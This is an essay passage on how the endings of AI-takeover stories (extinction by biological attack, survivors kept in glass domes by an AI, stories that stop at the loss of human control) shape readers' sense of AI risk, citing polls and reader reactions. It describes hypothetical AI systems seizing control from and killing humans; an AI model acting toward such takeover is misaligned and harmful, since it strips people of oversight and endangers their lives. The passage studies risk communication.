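An ending in which everyone dies makes the danger clear and addresses a fear that people already have. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. But such an ending also draws attention to the method of killing. Much of Buterin's reply to *AI 2027* is about whether people could survive the biological attack in 2030, although in the story they had probably lost their last plausible chance of control in 2027. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* observes that many newcomers get stuck on whether any AI could rearrange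 atoms as freely as such stories require. Readers who decide that it couldn't may also dismiss the loss of control, which requires no exotic technology.

Confident talk of extinction can also mislead people about what experts believe. Another reader of Soares's essay had assumed that nearly everyone in the field expected an unaligned AI to kill all humans, and was surprised to learn otherwise from the comments. This reader was then unsure whether "P(doom)", the usual shorthand for someone's estimate of the danger, meant the chance of extinction or of bad outcomes generally.

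Readers can see the loss of power more easily when a story has survivors, because someone is still there to miss it. But they may forget how few survived. The glass domes at the end of Clymer's story hold what is left of the 3% who lived through the war and the pandemic. Readers may also take the AI's kindness for granted, even though the survivors' lives depend entirely on it continuing.

A comfortable ending can fail to frighten people. Some readers of "Friendship is Optimal", a horror story, took it for wish-fulfilment. Teslo suggests that a world without work or a harmonious life beside a more powerful species may sound wonderful in fiction, but that people reject it once they picture living there. The Blue Rose poll fits this explanation but doesn't test it, because it collected opinions about these futures without comparing reactions to vague and detailed descriptions.

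If a story stops when humans lose control, readers have to imagine the ending, and they may imagine a milder one than the author expects, as Vox did with Christiano's slow failure. Even if a story makes clear exactly who lives and who dies, readers will tend to overlook the galaxies humanity never reaches, which are the greatest loss to someone who measures outcomes by resources. Readers can picture a dead city or a glass dome, but these stories have no character who can miss those galaxies.
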